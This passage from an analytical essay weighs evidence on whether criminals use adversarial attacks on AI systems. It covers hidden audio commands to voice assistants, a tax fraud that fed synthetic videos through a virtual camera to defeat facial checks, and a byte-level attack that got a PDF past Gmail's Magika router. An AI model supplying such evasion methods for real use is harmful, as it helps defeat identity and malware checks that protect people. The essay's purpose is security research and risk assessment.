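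PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, labels each case an incident or an exercise, but these labels can mislead. It lists ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals for getting past identity checks, as an incident, although the steps in the record are a hypothetical account of how a criminal could use the tool. The number of entries in such a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims.

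### The OECD's entry on AudioHijack

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and sorts events into incidents, which have led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor classes AudioHijack as an incident in its entry *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*.

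The headline correctly describes a demonstration. The explanation below it, which is marked as AI-generated, describes the harm as "realized or highly plausible", although the monitor is supposed to distinguish between the two. It then concludes that the event counts as an incident because of "direct harm".

The entry names no victim, because the voice agents took unauthorised actions only in Chen and colleagues' trials. It also mentions smart speakers and inaudible signals, which the trials did not test. Under the OECD's own distinction between incidents and hazards, AudioHijack is a hazard. The page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view, but an automated count of the monitor's incidents would include this one as an attack.

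### Broadcasts that set off voice assistants

Outside the laboratory, strangers have triggered voice assistants without using AI to craft the commands. In June 2014, an actor in a Microsoft television advertisement gave a voice command to an Xbox, and consoles in viewers' living rooms carried it out. In January 2017, a newsreader in San Diego reported that a child had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa. He repeated the child's words on air, and viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order one.

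Those were accidents, but Burger King triggered viewers' smart speakers on purpose in April 2017. An actor in its advertisement asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, so that the speakers would read out the Wikipedia article on the burger. Google blocked the advertisement's command within hours.

These cases confirm that a single broadcast can reach many devices at once, which is one part of the threat researchers describe. They provide no evidence about hidden commands, because everybody in the room could hear the words. The public complaints show that people notice audible commands. Burger King wanted that attention, but a thief trying to open doors would have a reason to hide the command.

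### Cloned voices that deceive people

Most fraud with cloned voices targets people rather than AI systems. In 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the head of a British energy company had transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI software. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-made imitations.

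The fraudsters in these cases did not need to get past speaker verification, because an employee with authority to make payments sent the money. A rise in such fraud is therefore little evidence of how secure Siri or a bank's voice login is, but it does show that criminals will use synthetic speech when it is profitable. Such fraud is hard to count reliably because victims recalling a phone call can seldom tell a cloned voice from a good human impression.

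The best-documented successful uses of cloned voices against a machine are the journalists' tests of their own bank accounts. The clearest evidence of criminals using AI-made inputs against machines involves faces.

### AI-made faces and identity checks

The main case is the Chinese tax fraud that Raff and colleagues included in their review. Two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, bought high-resolution photographs and personal details on the black market (South China Morning Post, *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*; Biometric Update, *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*). They used the details to open accounts in the tax system, which required a live view of the person's face.

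Software turned the still photographs into videos of people nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the fraudsters bought cheap phones with modified software and fed the videos to the facial check through a virtual camera, a program that substitutes a video file for the phone's live camera feed. Because they didn't film a screen, the videos had none of the glare and blur that might have exposed the trick. An attacker who uploads an audio file instead of playing it through a loudspeaker has the same advantage.

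The amount stolen is less certain than accounts usually suggest. MITRE (2023) reports losses of more than $77 million, and Biometric Update writes that the pair allegedly netted 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. But the South China Morning Post gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake tax invoices. A forged invoice is worth less to the forger than its face value, so the fraudsters may have earned much less.

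AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case under "Adversarial Example". That fits a broad definition of the term, but nothing in the records suggests that the fraudsters optimised the videos against the model. They convincingly imitated a live person, much as an attacker with a cloned voice imitates the owner.

Criminals can now buy tools for this kind of fraud. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for replacing a camera feed, collected from criminal forums, Telegram channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the 17 could swap faces live, and three of those could send the result to a virtual camera. None could clone a voice. The paid camera-feed tools cost roughly $10 to $3,000.

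According to the executive summary, some of the tools already produce live impersonation good enough to undermine identity checks. But the findings on face-swapping rely on claims from the tools' own websites and documentation, which the researchers did not test. They judged that most of the camera tools would have difficulty reliably beating a modern check. Sellers of criminal software also have an incentive to exaggerate, so the survey is better evidence of demand for these tools than of their success.

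The biometrics company iProov has provided better evidence that such tools can work. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that the company's attack team used widely available face-swapping and virtual-camera software to complete an identity check under a false name in a test environment. ATLAS published the result as a case study. The Chinese fraud is still the stronger evidence of what criminals have done, although it began in 2018 and identity checks have changed since.

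### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues began their study after a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The team, which included people from universities and companies, wanted to know whether this was true.

After the search of the AI Incident Database, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that examines web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Most of these pages differed from anything in the training data. The researchers then examined a small number of the others. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has a website with screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The evasive methods were the simple kind that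 NIST describes, such as cropping and blurring logos, and attackers have used them for decades.

This is direct evidence of what real attackers do, which is rare in this field. But the sample included only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a well-optimised attack as harmless with high confidence, so the experts would never have seen it. The study shows that simple methods are common among attacks that nearly failed, but it provides less evidence about attacks that succeeded completely.

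A second case concerned Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which one caught the message. A perturbation that fools one model may therefore not get a message past the whole system.

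The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack was better by the usual measure, since it needed fewer queries, but a criminal might well prefer the one that was ready sooner.

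Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the money and effort that attacks require. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Real attackers take the route that requires the least money and effort, so a weakness that is hard to exploit may never matter in practice. Raff and colleagues make a similar argument for security outside the model. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by addressing whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

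### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what an outsider could see and change in their systems, and compared the answers with what published attacks assume. The anonymous survey ran from April to July 2023.

Only 4.1% of the respondents, about 11 people, described a system in which outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs, as a full-access attack requires. In total, 34.6% described a system in which outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could see the model. A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to the data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

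The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares the answers with 11 published attacks on closed models, grouped by the fewest queries each needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
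| Unlimited | 16% | – |

The remaining fifth or so did not answer. Systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks needed a number in between. An attack using 30,000 queries, the most that Occam needs, would have been possible on 17% to 24% of the respondents' systems. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume that attackers can do more than is realistic, but also that every type of attack they examined was possible on some real systems. They mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported attacks of this kind on their own systems, so the lack of public records doesn't mean that nobody has seen one.

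The 4.1% figure is weak evidence about voice agents. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from someone else and trained it further, so an attacker may be able to study a related public model. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, which many developers now use to build voice agents. Respondents described their systems from their own knowledge, most came from Europe and North America, and the published results don't report speech systems separately.

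### Malware and network intrusion

Network-intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of an attack, have also used machine learning for years and face attackers every day. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why optimised attacks are impractical there. An outsider can't see the model's gradients, and the system isn't designed to answer an outsider's queries. The attacker also can't change features of the traffic freely, because many of them depend on one another and the traffic still has to function. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model take less effort.

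*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that models in use change over time, which earlier reviews of such attacks had not considered. An input that worked last month may fail after the model is retrained.

This comparison is only partly reassuring for voice systems. A network intruder seldom learns whether an alarm has gone off, but a voice assistant answers aloud, which helps an attacker tell whether a command worked, and anyone can buy one to practise on. Sound is also easier to alter than network traffic, since most small changes leave it playable. Updates hinder attackers in both fields, as Siri's sudden resistance to the Devil's Whisper songs in 2019 suggests.

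In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked the program that Gmail uses to check attachments. Thorough scanning is slow, so a small model called Magika first identifies each file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters it used in Gmail, so outsiders had full access to one part of a commercial product.

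Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers looked for bytes in that selection that they could change without damaging the file, such as comments in a PDF, and used the gradient to choose among them. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats. A misidentified PDF might go to a scanner for Windows programs, which would not check for the threats found in PDFs.

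The researchers also got one malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, with Google's permission. Besides using the optimised bytes, they removed the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail also uses file extensions to decide where to send an attachment, and started with a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect. The recipient's computer then had to recognise the file without its ending, as Ubuntu 22 did. This one success shows that the attack was possible under these conditions, but not how often a criminal could have used it.

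Google responded by no longer using the public parameters. Retraining the model from a different random starting point reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed ten bytes, but an attacker who trained several substitute models could regain much of that difference. Google has also put a stronger defence into Gmail, which limits a well-resourced attacker to a 20% success rate even with 50 changed bytes. Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest choice. They present Gmail as an exception, because fooling the small model was easier than disguising the malware from the specialised scanner.

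### How much the missing records can show

One reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that a successful hidden attack leaves nothing to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a main limitation of research based on incident databases, and hidden sounds must suffer from it more than most attacks. If a share q of attacks ends up in a public record, the chance that n attacks leave no record at all is

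(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that an attack leaves a record, is 1%, there is only a 5% chance that 300 attacks would leave none; if q is one in 10,000, it would take 30,000 attacks to bring the chance that low. The lack of records therefore rules out a large number of attacks only if a reasonable share of them would be recorded.

That share depends on the attacker's aim. People usually notice stolen money but might never notice that their calendar was stolen. The Chinese fraudsters deceived the facial check without raising an alarm, but their invoices left a trail that brought them to court in less than two years. A command hidden in a popular video would also reach so many homes that somebody would probably notice an assistant acting strangely, as viewers did in San Diego. The reply is convincing for quiet spying on a few people, but much less so for large-scale theft.

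Another reply is that attackers have far better access than they had in 2022. Gmail's file router and the AudioHijack tests on Microsoft's and Mistral's services support this. The better access seriously weakens the claim that outsiders never see the model. It doesn't answer the argument about effort, since an attacker with full access may still find it easier to send a phishing email. Google's response also shows that a company can remove some of that access.

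The remaining reply is that automation lowers the skill an attack requires. Coding agents have already improved attacks on pictures and text. If preparing an optimised sound took $500 of computing and no expertise, an attacker who played it to 10,000 people would pay five cents per person. But AI also makes simpler methods cheaper, such as phishing emails and voice cloning. The methods should be compared by cost per successful attack, but nobody has done this for voice systems. Optimised sounds would become more attractive to attackers if better defences blocked the simpler methods first.

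### The forecasts of 2018

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI over roughly the next five years. They expected new attacks to include impersonation with synthetic speech, automated hacking, and the use of adversarial examples and poisoned training data to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

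The forecast about synthetic speech came true quickly. The energy company lost its money the following year, and fraudsters have since faked whole video calls. Another forecast was that AI would make existing kinds of attack cheaper and more widespread. The trade in face-swapping tools fits that forecast, though sales don't show how many buyers succeeded.

The forecast about adversarial examples has come true in the laboratory, but it is doubtful whether it has come true elsewhere. The Chinese tax fraud, which began in the year of the report, counts if an adversarial example is any altered input that fools a model. Under the narrower definition, an input optimised against a model, there is still no evidence of criminal use, and the evidence for audio attacks consists of demonstrations by researchers.
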